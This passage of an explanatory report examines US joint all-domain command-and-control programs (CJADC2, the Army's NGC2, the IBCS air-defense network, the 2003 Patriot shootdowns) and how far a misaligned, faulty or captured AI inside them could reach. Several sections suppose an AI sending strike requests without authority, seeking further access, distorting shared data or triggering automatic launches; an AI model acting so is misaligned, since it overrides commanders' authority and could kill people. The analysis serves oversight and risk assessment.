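# Joint all-domain command and control and the concentration of network access

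## What all-domain command and control is, and what access and authority mean

Joint all-domain command and control is the American armed forces' effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. A domain is a setting in which forces operate: air, land, sea, space or cyberspace. "Joint" means that several services take part. The Defense Department now calls the effort Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, where "combined" means that several countries take part. China and several American allies have comparable projects.

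These projects depend on an integration layer, which is shared software that takes in data from many systems and sends information or instructions back to them. Armed forces have begun to put AI into that software. How much the AI could see and do depends on details such as which systems the software connects and what each account is allowed to do. Understanding those details requires knowing how a military headquarters works.

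### From detecting a target to striking it

*Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote for Congress, defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a commander over assigned forces". In practice, a commander decides, a staff turns the decision into orders, and units carry them out and report back. Part of this work is choosing targets, ranking them and matching a response to each.

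A sensor is anything that detects, such as a radar, a satellite or the camera on a drone. A shooter is anything that can act on what the sensor detected, such as a fighter aircraft, a destroyer or an artillery battery. For decades, sensors reported to a central command post, and the staff there directed the shooters. For example, the E-3, an aircraft with a large radar on its back, reported to headquarters.

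American officers divide the process linking sensor to shooter into six steps, called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which together make up the kill chain. Finding means detecting something that may be a target. Fixing means establishing what and where it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. In the target step, staff choose a weapon, check the strike against the rules and the risk to civilians, and obtain a decision. A unit then engages the target, and somebody assesses what the strike did. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the phrase grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that the United States would be able to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the earth's surface. The steps have since become doctrine and appear in the Joint Chiefs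 of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the joint manual on targeting.

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes an air strike aimed at Saddam Hussein. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, American forces received a report that he was in a certain Baghdad neighborhood. Controllers diverted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had hit the address. About 48 minutes passed before the bomber changed course, and flying there and dropping the bombs took only about twelve more. Better networks could shorten the first period, but they would not necessarily have improved the report. Hussein survived, and American troops captured him that December.

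Most air strikes are far less hurried. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead to produce an air tasking order, a schedule of missions that usually covers one day. A headquarters typically has about five of these orders at different stages at once. Targets that turn up after the day's order has gone out are handled through "dynamic targeting", as happened in Baghdad.

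The same doctrine describes how commanders delegate the authority to strike. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, approves the planned missions. The officer in charge of air operations then passes engagement authority to the crews who will fly them, and the crews must still follow the rules of engagement and the special instructions that come with the order. A pilot's authority therefore covers a particular mission on a particular day and can be traced to the person who granted it.

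### The analyst in the swivel chair

An operations center receives data from many systems on many displays. According to GAO, an analyst reads one system, judges what matters, and types it into another. Officials call this "swivel chair" analysis because the analyst turns from screen to screen. The process is slow and keeps data in separate systems, where software cannot search or compare it.

Part of the cause is that each service built its own tactical network. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022) notes that Army networks could not interface with those of the Navy or Air Force. The services also use different data formats.

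Secrecy is another cause, because the military runs separate networks for different levels of classification. *Network Services*, a Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) catalog from 2012 or earlier, lists three of them. NIPRNet carries sensitive but unclassified work and connects to the public internet. SIPRNet carries material up to secret, and an older version of the catalog, *Network Services (NS)*, described it as the department's largest interoperable network for command-and-control data. JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. Information that an analyst reads on JWICS does not automatically appear on a SIPRNet screen on the same desk.

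Linking data systems can change the work a good deal. Planners at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used to get operational plans and supply information from separate groups and combine them in documents and slides. After the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) linked the two data systems, planners could see at once whether a proposed operation would run into supply problems. The command also told GAO that data-sharing tools from one of the office's experiments had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. The command's figure measures only the number of targets, not how many of the additional ones were the right ones.

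When a person has to retype a report from one system into another, a practice known as the "swivel chair", they read it before it enters the second system, and a program in the first system cannot write to the second. Nobody designed the practice to provide these safeguards, and integration is meant to remove the retyping. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) anticipates automatic "machine-to-machine transactions" that would draw data directly from the sensors. This would remove both the delay and the human review, unless someone deliberately adds a check.

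### From JADC2 to CJADC2

The department set out the goals of JADC2 in 2019 and held the first exercise that December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Capabilities* (2020), US Northern Command led the exercise, which simulated a cruise missile attack on the American homeland. It included F-22 and F-35 aircraft, a Navy destroyer, an Army Sentinel radar, a mobile artillery system, and commercial sensors in space and on the ground. In January 2020 the deputy secretary of defense chartered a team from across the department to coordinate the work.

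The early slogan for JADC2 was "every sensor to every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard it as unrealistic and unhelpful. Officials also compared the idea to Uber, because JADC2 would match a target with the best-placed weapon much as Uber's software matches a rider with a well-placed driver. The comparison leaves out the commander, since a strike needs someone with the right to order it, while an Uber match needs only the rider's and the driver's approval.

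By 2022 the Department of Defense instead described three functions: sense, make sense and act. The strategy summary also lists integration with nuclear command and control as one of five lines of effort. The public text on that integration is a single sentence beginning "Where appropriate".

The word "Combined" was added to the name in 2023. Demarest (2023), in *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials*, quotes Margie Palmieri, then deputy head of the CDAO, who wanted to signal that American forces "operate and fight with our allies and partners all the time". She added that the designs had to include data sharing with allies from the start. The Army and Air Force had already used the longer acronym in a 2020 agreement.

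CJADC2 is a capability, not a single machine or program. The Defense Department requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in fiscal year 2025, but that money goes to many systems, including the Maven Smart System, the main American software for joint command and targeting. GAO found that the services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation. The closest thing to a specification is an October 2024 requirements document with twelve functions. Some concern data, such as tracking targets persistently. Others are closer to command, such as generating courses of action and selecting the best, or managing authorities like the rules of engagement. A person or machine therefore can't have access to CJADC2 itself, only to particular systems and, through them, to whatever those systems connect with.

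The official names have since changed again. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order changes no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*; researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human beings. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. An order of September 2025 made "Department of War" a secondary name for the Defense Department, but a formal change would take an act of Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's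 Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains. On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). From here on, this report uses "AI" and "the Defense Department" or "the Pentagon", and calls the office the CDAO for anything it did before that date and the Super Intelligence Office afterwards.

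### Access, permission and authority

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has traditionally treated command and control as two separate subjects, the authority to command forces and the technology used to do it. For an AI inside a command network, it helps to divide the technical side further.

Access is the set of systems and data that a person or program can reach. A permission is a technical right, enforced by software, to perform a specific action on a system or piece of data. It may allow the holder to read data, recommend actions to people, or task units or machines, which means sending them instructions to carry out. Authority is the right to decide or order something, and it comes from law, policy or a commander.

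Suppose a headquarters installs a program that drafts strike requests and gives it an account on the system that carries them to an artillery battery. The commander has ruled that an officer must approve each request. But the technician who set up the account also allowed the program to send requests, perhaps to make testing easier, and nobody changed the setting afterward. The program now has access to the system and permission to send requests, but it has no authority to send one without the officer's approval.

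If the program sends a request anyway, the message arrives in the proper format from a recognized account, without any break-in. The crew may ask who approved it, or their software may reject any message without an officer's signature. If neither happens, the battery may fire. The commander's rule restrains the program only where a person or software enforces it. An officer can also have the authority to order a strike but lack an account that lets her send the order.

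Authority can become partly automatic. In its 2022 strategy, the Department of Defense argued that AI tools would create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". A commander would decide in advance what subordinates may do if a certain event occurs, and the authority would take effect when it did. There are good reasons for this, since a missile in flight leaves little time to ask for permission. But somebody or something has to report that the event has occurred. If an AI component (any AI model or agent that runs inside the command network) makes the report and it is false, it could trigger a decision that a person made weeks earlier for different circumstances, even if the component has no permission to task anyone.

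The Congressional Research Service saw a related difficulty in 2022. The military had said it would keep people involved throughout its decisions, but the question of who decides begins to merge with the question of how when an algorithm recommends an action to a commander who may not understand how it got there. The commander keeps full authority, but it is harder to tell how much of the deciding she still does. Analysts were also already asking who would hold authority over an operation that crosses domains, because commanders have traditionally delegated authority within each domain.

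For any AI in such a network, it therefore matters what its place in the integration layer would let it do if it were misaligned, faulty or captured. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A faulty one makes mistakes, and a captured one takes instructions from an intruder. All three start with the same account and permissions, so much of this assessment does not depend on how likely one thinks misalignment is. But a misaligned or captured AI might look for further access, while a faulty one would mostly do damage through the connections it already uses.

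An AI that steers one missile can send it to the wrong place. The harm may be terrible, but the missile's range and warhead limit it. In the integration layer, the same AI might alter the picture that several headquarters share or, if it had permission to task units, send instructions to many of them. Its blast radius (everything its failure could affect, weighted by consequence) would then depend on connections that other people had made for other reasons.

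The Pentagon is already introducing AI agents into this kind of work. These agents use software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. The CDAO reported that it had launched an "Agent Network" with US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters responsible for any war with China, and planned to deploy the first "targeting agents" within a year.

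## The American programs and how far they are joined

Each American service is building its own part of CJADC2. The Air Force has its battle network, the Navy has Project Overmatch, and the Army has Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The Joint Fires Network matches targets with weapons from any of the services. The more these networks merge, the further an AI inside one of them could reach.

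Accounts of how far they have merged differ widely. In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon had a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2, as Demarest (2024) reported in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*. In April 2025 GAO warned that the department would probably achieve CJADC2 "much more slowly and inefficiently, if at all", because it had no framework to guide spending or measure progress. GAO had interviewed officials at all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, and officials at several of them could not explain how their own projects contributed to the whole. Hicks and GAO could both have been right, because Hicks was describing a first working capability that grew out of a series of experiments, while GAO was judging the entire department.

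GAO recommended that the department create such a framework, share the lessons of its experiments more widely, and address the main obstacles to sharing data. The department accepted the second and third recommendations but only partly accepted the first, replying that its existing process for managing related programs could serve the same purpose. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three as open, meaning it had not confirmed any corrective action, though the department may have started some.

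### The Air Force, the Navy and the Joint Fires Network

The Air Force's battle network consists of roughly 50 programs that link sensors, weapons and supply systems. The office that runs them dates from 2022 and has grown from about 200 people to thousands, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Big IT Programs Need ‘Course Correction,’ General Says*. The core effort is the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), for which the service requested more than $1 billion in fiscal year 2026, nearly twice as much as the year before.

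One office manages the 50 programs, but this does not mean they are connected. In September 2025, Major General Luke Cropsey, who then ran the office, said his staff would need another three months to draft a strategy for combining them (Breaking Defense, *Joint Fires Network will complete transition from R&D to acquisition program*, 2025). Some of the programs were obsolete or duplicated others. In February 2026, the U.S. Air Force was still describing its focus as "maturing architecture".

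The office has also tried out AI for choosing weapons. At an event in Las Vegas, teams built software to help battle managers pick the best available weapon for a target. In *DAF BATTLE NETWORK 'as lethal as ever,' says C3BM leader* (Blumenstein, 2025), Major General Bob Claude said that not all of the options it generated were viable. He expected more careful coding and testing to reduce the bad ones. The software only recommended weapons, so a battle manager could discard an option that made no sense.

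The Navy has said much less about Project Overmatch, which it began in 2020 to connect its ships, aircraft and weapons. Officers cite competition with Russia and China as the reason for the secrecy. In March 2024 the commander of the Third Fleet said at least three carrier strike groups, each an aircraft carrier and its escorts, had the new networking, according to C4ISRNet's *Overmatch networking installed on 3 carrier strike groups, says Boyle* (2024). That appears to be the latest public count. The Navy has also connected Overmatch to some allies, as Defense Daily reported in *Project Overmatch Expands To Other Carrier Groups, Ally Connections*. It wants to use the project to link crewed ships with a future fleet of uncrewed ones.

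Overmatch also prepares crews to operate when communications are poor, as DVIDS, the military's media service, explains in *Anticipating the Future Fight*. Commanders want this because an enemy would jam their radios. The same training would help if the Navy had to disconnect a faulty AI from the network, since a crew that can work through an outage doesn't need the software back right away.

The Joint Fires Network comes closest to the original idea of connecting any sensor to any shooter. Work on it began in 2019 to manage the huge number of targets and weapons in a possible war with China. One official described the problem to Breaking Defense as "who should shoot who?" The network combines targeting data in a shared layer that staff use to plan strikes across a theater. Blumenstein, writing for the Air Force, credits it with the speed and unity of command that come from "true machine-to-machine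 targeting and fire control".

An office led by the Air Force took over the Joint Fires Network on October 1, 2025. *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (Blumenstein, 2026) reports that the office's head, Colonel Alex Constantine, described the task as turning a prototype into a system with the support of a program of record (a formal program with its own long-term budget). Security rules limit access to the network for now. According to HigherGov's *Joint Fires Network*, a commercial site's summary of budget documents, the network operates inside a special access program, which admits only people cleared for that program. If so, an AI with an ordinary secret-level account elsewhere could not use that account to log in.

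### NGC2 layer by layer

The Army has published more about NGC2 than the other services have about their networks. Its older command systems each served one function, such as artillery, supply or airspace control. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), NGC2 is meant to replace them with a common stack of four layers, each with its own program manager.

Suppose a soldier marks an enemy tank on a tablet. The program on the screen belongs to the application layer. A radio or satellite link, part of the transport layer, carries the report to a server, which is part of the infrastructure layer. The data layer then makes the report available in a form other programs can use. The artillery staff, the intelligence staff and the division commander may use different applications but would all read the same report.

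The layer an AI was in would determine what it could do. An AI in a single application could read whatever the data layer supplied to that application and write back whatever the layer accepted. In the transport layer, it might delay or block messages, although encryption could keep it from reading them. An AI with permission to change records in the data layer could alter what every application showed. The Army expects the data layer itself to provide AI and machine-learning services.

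The data layer is also the cheapest of the four. The Army requested $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026, of which GAO attributes $140 million to data, $215 million to applications, and nearly $3 billion to infrastructure and transport. Most of the money buys equipment such as radios and servers, so spending is a poor guide to where access is concentrated.

For about a year the Army tested two versions of the software. Anduril, a defense technology company, led the work with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin led it with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software as the baseline for the common data layer, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). Palantir's Foundry software is part of the system that moves data between front-line devices and remote servers.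 Lockheed still leads the work with the 25th, but it now helps install Anduril's data layer there. Anduril hoped to finish the installation by the end of the year.

A flaw in the common baseline could affect every unit that receives it, whereas with two versions, a flaw in one company's data layer would have affected only the units that used it. But the common baseline should make it easier for the divisions to share data, and it gives the Army one data layer to inspect and repair. On September 30 the Army gave Anduril a further contract, worth $162.8 million at first and up to $1.8 billion in total, as Ceder reported in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). Two weeks later the Army announced awards to nine other companies to build applications on the same baseline.

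### From one division to eleven

The largest test so far took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert, during the Army's Project Convergence exercise series. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, it involved nearly 9,000 soldiers in six brigades and more than 2,000 fires missions (artillery and similar strikes). It was a mock battle in which tanks and snipers fired blanks. Axios reported in *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* that NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in a single interface.

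Each of those applications needs some access to the shared data. An internal Army memo criticized the prototype's security in September 2025. At Fort Irwin, officials later told Axios that they review each application's code before admitting it and keep scanning it afterward. They said monitoring tools had recently quarantined an application that behaved unusually.

Soldiers found live tracking of their own forces and some of the AI applications useful. But equipment overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications lacked data the soldiers needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use the tablets. A whiteboard is slow to update, but a unit can check the shared picture against it for errors.

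The Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" at the end of the exercise. In the same announcement, Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps (a corps directs several divisions) with all four layers by the end of September 2032.

In August 2026 GAO found that the Army could not tell whether it would meet this goal. The Army had no detailed schedule of which units would receive NGC2 in which year after 2027, and no estimate of the whole effort's lifetime cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division cost an estimated $1 billion or more. At that price, equipping 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the corps or later upkeep, though Army officials expect the cost to vary with the type of division.

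The Army accepted both of GAO's recommendations but replied that the criticism was already out of date. Its schedule now runs to 2032, if funded, and gives the number of divisions to equip each year, though it lists specific units only two years ahead. This schedule answers part of GAO's criticism, since Congress can now compare each year's deliveries with a target. The cost estimate remained unfinished. The Army said that it had projected costs through 2032 and that its cost analysts were checking them.

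Funding for the next stage was also uncertain. In October 2026 the commander of I Corps, which covers the Indo-Pacific, said that equipping his formation by the end of fiscal year 2027 depended on available resources (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026). Ceder puts the Army's 2027 request for NGC2 at $904 million, while Axios puts it at $4 billion. The larger figure may include more of the radios and servers, which made up most of the previous year's request.

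Units are receiving the layers in different orders. III Armored Corps in Texas began with only transport and infrastructure, which replace a network that the Army started fielding in 2004, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). I Corps was due to receive all four layers, starting with software in October. The Army plans to install transport and infrastructure across the whole force by fiscal year 2029. After that, units should be able to get the shared data layer largely by installing software, so access could spread faster than equipment deliveries would suggest.

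### One screen and many networks

For fiscal year 2027 the Defense Department requested more than $2 billion for command software, most of it to expand use of the Maven Smart System. Officials wrote that they wanted to consolidate such software "onto a single pane of glass" (one common display) within the year, and in the same documents described the current state as "fragmented deployments", as DefenseScoop reported in *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). Two years earlier the department had planned to spend about $103 million on the same program.

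CDAO officials had told GAO for its 2025 audit that the department would have no single data repository or integration layer. The two plans are compatible, because one screen can draw on many separate databases. But the software behind the screen needs permission to read each database. Access can therefore become concentrated in one program even if the data stay in separate databases, and an AI with that program's permissions could read all of them. Whether it could also change records or send instructions would depend on what each connected system allowed.

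Several obstacles make these systems hard to join. GAO found that commanders would need links among hundreds of critical systems to control a contested battlefield. Many of the systems have proprietary interfaces that other companies' software cannot easily use. Officials also tend to classify command data highly and bar its release to foreigners, and those labels are hard to change later. A military department can decide how secret its data is, but that authority alone does not let it move the data between classification levels. Intelligence agencies often withhold data from the wider department. Like the "swivel chair" practice of moving data between systems by hand, these obstacles slow commanders but would also slow a misaligned AI.

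Only some of the connections are used in real operations so far. Planners at US Central Command use the combined operational and supply data, several headquarters use the Maven Smart System, and carrier groups have deployed with Overmatch equipment. Brown reports in *C3BM celebrates third year with innovation, integration* that an Air Force prototype, the Tactical Operations Center-Light, has provided network connections for battle managers in the Horn of Africa. The services do not publish how often staff rely on these tools, so it is hard to say which are in daily use.

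Other connections have worked mainly in exercises. In 2025 airmen connected the same Air Force prototype with other services' equipment at Project Convergence. In May 2026 the 25th Infantry Division joined sensors, artillery and airspace systems through one data platform, working simultaneously from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines, according to DVIDS's *Army and industry align common data baseline* (2026). NGC2 has run at full-division scale only in training.

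The most ambitious links are still plans. The Air Force intends the Joint Fires Network to feed its battle network, but in early 2026 it described this link as part of the future design. It is also still developing an internet-style network for aircraft in flight. At the conference Blumenstein covered, Cropsey called this "simple to say, not so simple to do."

Access is thus concentrated inside some organizations, but much less so across the services. An AI with broad permissions in the 4th Infantry Division's data layer could distort what the entire division sees. No public account describes a permanent connection that would let it also direct a Navy destroyer or an Air Force squadron. Within the Army, the data layer may reach the higher headquarters first. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control programs, told DefenseScoop that supplying data and applications to those headquarters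 is simpler than getting radios and computers to front-line units.

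## IBCS, the Army's fire-control network for air and missile defense

NGC2 mostly supplies information to people, who then give orders. The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) also controls weapons. It connects air-defense radars and missile launchers that the Army originally bought as separate systems, so that a launcher can fire at a target its own radar can't detect.

Fire control means aiming a weapon and guiding it to its target, and it needs much more accurate and current data than a map does. A commander can still use a report that places an enemy tank 100 meters from its true position. For a cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second, a position report two seconds old would be off by half a kilometer. Software can predict where the missile will be, but the prediction fails if the missile turns. The radars' clocks must also agree closely, and each radar's own position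 must be recorded accurately, or two radars tracking one missile could report it in two places.

### From radar to interceptor

Suppose a cruise missile is flying low toward an air base. A rotating Sentinel radar detects it first, and a Patriot radar detects it soon afterward. Hardware kits connect both radars to the fire-control network, according to the *2025 Annual Report* of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions.

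IBCS compares the two radars' reports. If they match in position, speed and time, it merges them into one track, a constantly updated record of where the object is and where it is going. IBCS then tries to identify the object. A radar can send a radio challenge, called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. A missing answer is weak evidence by itself that an aircraft is hostile, because its equipment may have failed. The software also considers how the object is flying.

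The software then calculates which launchers could intercept the missile in time. The Army calls this approach "any sensor, best weapon". Williams (2026), technical director of the Army office that manages IBCS, explains in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* that it can save the most advanced interceptors for the hardest targets. Sharing radar data also lets some units defend a larger area and makes two units less likely to fire at the same target, according to CSIS's *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS)*.

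A crew in an engagement operations center, a mobile shelter that holds eight to ten people according to Army Technology, authorizes the launch. The crew also watches the merged picture and directs the radars. Once in the air, the interceptor may need fresh data. DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)* describes a newer launcher under IBCS whose missile receives updates on the target's track over a data link and also has an infrared seeker to find the target.

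Mobile communications stations called relays carry data between the radars, launchers and centers. A radar or launcher can join the network through a relay without being next to a center. If an attack destroys part of the network, the rest automatically sends data by another route, according to Williams. This rerouting would also make a faulty program harder to isolate, since cutting one link might not be enough. Soldiers would have to shut the program down where it runs or block its account.

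### Flight tests and fielding in Poland

In August 2025 the Army tested IBCS against a target that imitated an aircraft or cruise missile. IBCS tracked and classified the target with the help of a new radar, the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor, and calculated how to engage it. A Patriot interceptor then destroyed it. This was the first live firing with production hardware, according to ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test*, a release from Northrop Grumman, which builds IBCS. The company says all 32 flight tests since 2015 have succeeded.

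The October test was closer to real use because soldiers ran it as part of a formal operational evaluation. On October 2, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, an air-defense battalion tracked two maneuvering targets, identified them as hostile and destroyed each with the first interceptor fired at it. Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, describes the setting as "a contested environment" but gives no details. The targets stood in for cruise missiles, and Navy participants joined the network, according to ASDNews' *IBCS Intercepts Cruise Missiles in Key Test*, another company release.

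These tests are good evidence that the whole chain works, from radar to interceptor, but weaker evidence of how IBCS would perform in a large attack, when dozens of missiles and drones might arrive together among friendly aircraft. Testers usually study such attacks by connecting real equipment to simulated threats. The simulations for IBCS had problems that delayed the start of the evaluation, and the program had not fully fixed them. In its report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E therefore gave no new verdict on whether IBCS was effective, suitable for use or able to survive an attack. It expected the remaining tests, including repeats, to end between January and March 2026.

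The report gives no result for cyber survivability either. The plan included searching for weaknesses with the program's cooperation and then staging a mock attack, both on real hardware and software in a simulated setting. The Army also planned a cyber and electronic warfare test with live aircraft. DOT&E intended to put its conclusions in a classified report. Its first full evaluation, from March 2023, is also classified. In the next year's chapter on the program, *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, DOT&E recommended that the Army finish correcting the deficiencies listed in that evaluation.

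More is public about the newer launcher, which in 2024 had frequent communications faults with the engagement operations center during simulated missions. The Army tested the launcher and its magazine against cyberattack, but not the connected platoon, so DOT&E couldn't determine whether the system would survive such an attack. That gap matters for any such network because an intruder or a misaligned AI could use one component's trusted connection to reach another.

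In December 2025, Poland's defense ministry declared full operational capability for its medium-range air defenses, which use IBCS with Patriot radars and launchers, according to EDR Magazine's *Poland declares Integrated Battle Command System fully combat-ready* (2025). Poland was the first NATO ally of the United States to reach that stage, and it did so before the American evaluation had finished. The declaration covers only the first phase of the program, and the next is to expand the system to eight batteries.

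### Who may fire

Engagement authority is the right to order a shot at an aircraft or missile. In a theater of war, it comes from the joint force commander and the area air defense commander, who may delegate it to a local commander to defend a base, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases*. When an attack is imminent, even the leader of a small team with short-range missiles may receive it, according to the U.S. Army (2020) field manual on air and missile defense. The commander who delegates the authority remains responsible for how the team uses it.

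Automatic modes change how people exercise this authority. Patriot, which the Army has used since the 1980s, has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Identification has a separate setting, automatic or manual, according to a 1987 U.S. Army manual. A crew could therefore let the software identify an object and still decide whether to fire.

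A commander who permits automatic engagement approves in advance every shot the software's criteria produce. The case for doing so against ballistic missiles is strong. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, accepts that these engagements are too fast and complex for people to control each step. But he objected to using the automatic mode against aircraft, because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly.

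IBCS also has a mode in which it can launch without the operator's approval. At an arms fair in 2025, a Northrop Grumman spokesperson told Army Technology that the system would recommend a response and "launch on its own, unless you deny it". Whether a particular unit may use this capability depends on its commander and the rules of engagement.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on March 23, local time. As the Tornado began to descend, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both men on the aircraft.

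The United Kingdom's inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The aircraft's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler form of IFF. Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, based on missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The battery was waiting for communications equipment and could reach its headquarters only through a neighboring unit, so its crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. If the battery's crew had waited to fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

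US Central Command nevertheless concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew made the final decision to launch, but they had little evidence apart from the software's classification, which their training had taught them to trust.

On April 2 a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to a Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each site's report made operators at the other sites more confident that it was a missile. The command center then ordered a battery to launch two missiles.

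Hawley, who studied both incidents for the Army, gives a different account of that order. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby so they could check again before any shot. The officer at the command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley says radar interference had produced a false missile track, and the interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18. The full inquiry is not public, so outsiders can't resolve the disagreement. If Hawley is right, standby was the only remaining check, and the officer removed it without realizing that he was authorizing a shot.

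The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, considered Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. But those engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights, and with that much traffic even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The board criticized the IFF system, the poor links between air-defense systems, and a largely automatic way of operating suited to heavier missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control.

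Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes an Army inquiry's harsher conclusion that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. In 2017 Hawley still thought the training was too short. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

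IBCS addresses part of what went wrong in the Tornado shootdown, since a crew that isolated might now see tracks from other units' radars. Misidentification is not confined to old equipment, however. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). In that case, the connected units reinforced one another's mistake. Several radars can expose a false track if they observe the object independently. But if the error is in the software that merges their reports, every engagement operations center could receive the same wrong track, and their agreement would not show that the track was correct.

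### From interceptors to offensive weapons

A radar that tracks an incoming missile can also help locate its launcher, because software can trace the missile's path back to its starting point. In April 2026 Williams wrote that a rapid link from defense to attack had been prototyped with IBCS in earlier tests. IBCS would pass the launch point to offensive weapons for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision". Speed matters because destroying a launcher before it moves could prevent further attacks.

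This would increase the harm one false track could cause. An offensive missile fired at a false launch point will hit whatever is there, possibly close to homes or inside a country that is not at war, whereas an interceptor fired at a missile that doesn't exist will usually hit nothing. The F/A-18 was an exception in Hawley's account. An automated engagement would also leave staff little time for their usual checks on a ground target.

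The network could also help forces attack before the enemy fires. In another of Williams's examples, a friendly aircraft finds an enemy missile site and sends its position through IBCS so that other forces can destroy it. Army doctrine describes air-defense fires as defensive, with the enemy choosing when to attack. Connecting IBCS to offensive weapons would remove that limit unless commanders still required separate approval for the strike. Williams does not say who would give that approval, or whether the tests used the automated option.

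The mode would matter just as much for an AI component inside IBCS. If the Army used one to identify tracks, it could mislead a crew that authorized each launch, but the crew could compare its label with the radar data and call another unit. In automatic mode, its label could determine whether a launcher fired. It could also label an incoming missile as friendly and leave a base undefended. An AI that chose weapons could use up scarce interceptors on decoys.

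Once a commander turned on the automatic mode, such an AI could fire interceptors without further approval, and its decisions could kill people within seconds. But it would control only a narrow class of weapons, because interceptors have a limited range, each launcher carries only a few, and their targets are in the air. Unless the Army fields the link to offensive weapons, the AI could endanger aircraft within range and the people the interceptors protect, but it could not order an artillery strike or move a brigade.

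## Maven Smart System, Lattice and other shared data platforms

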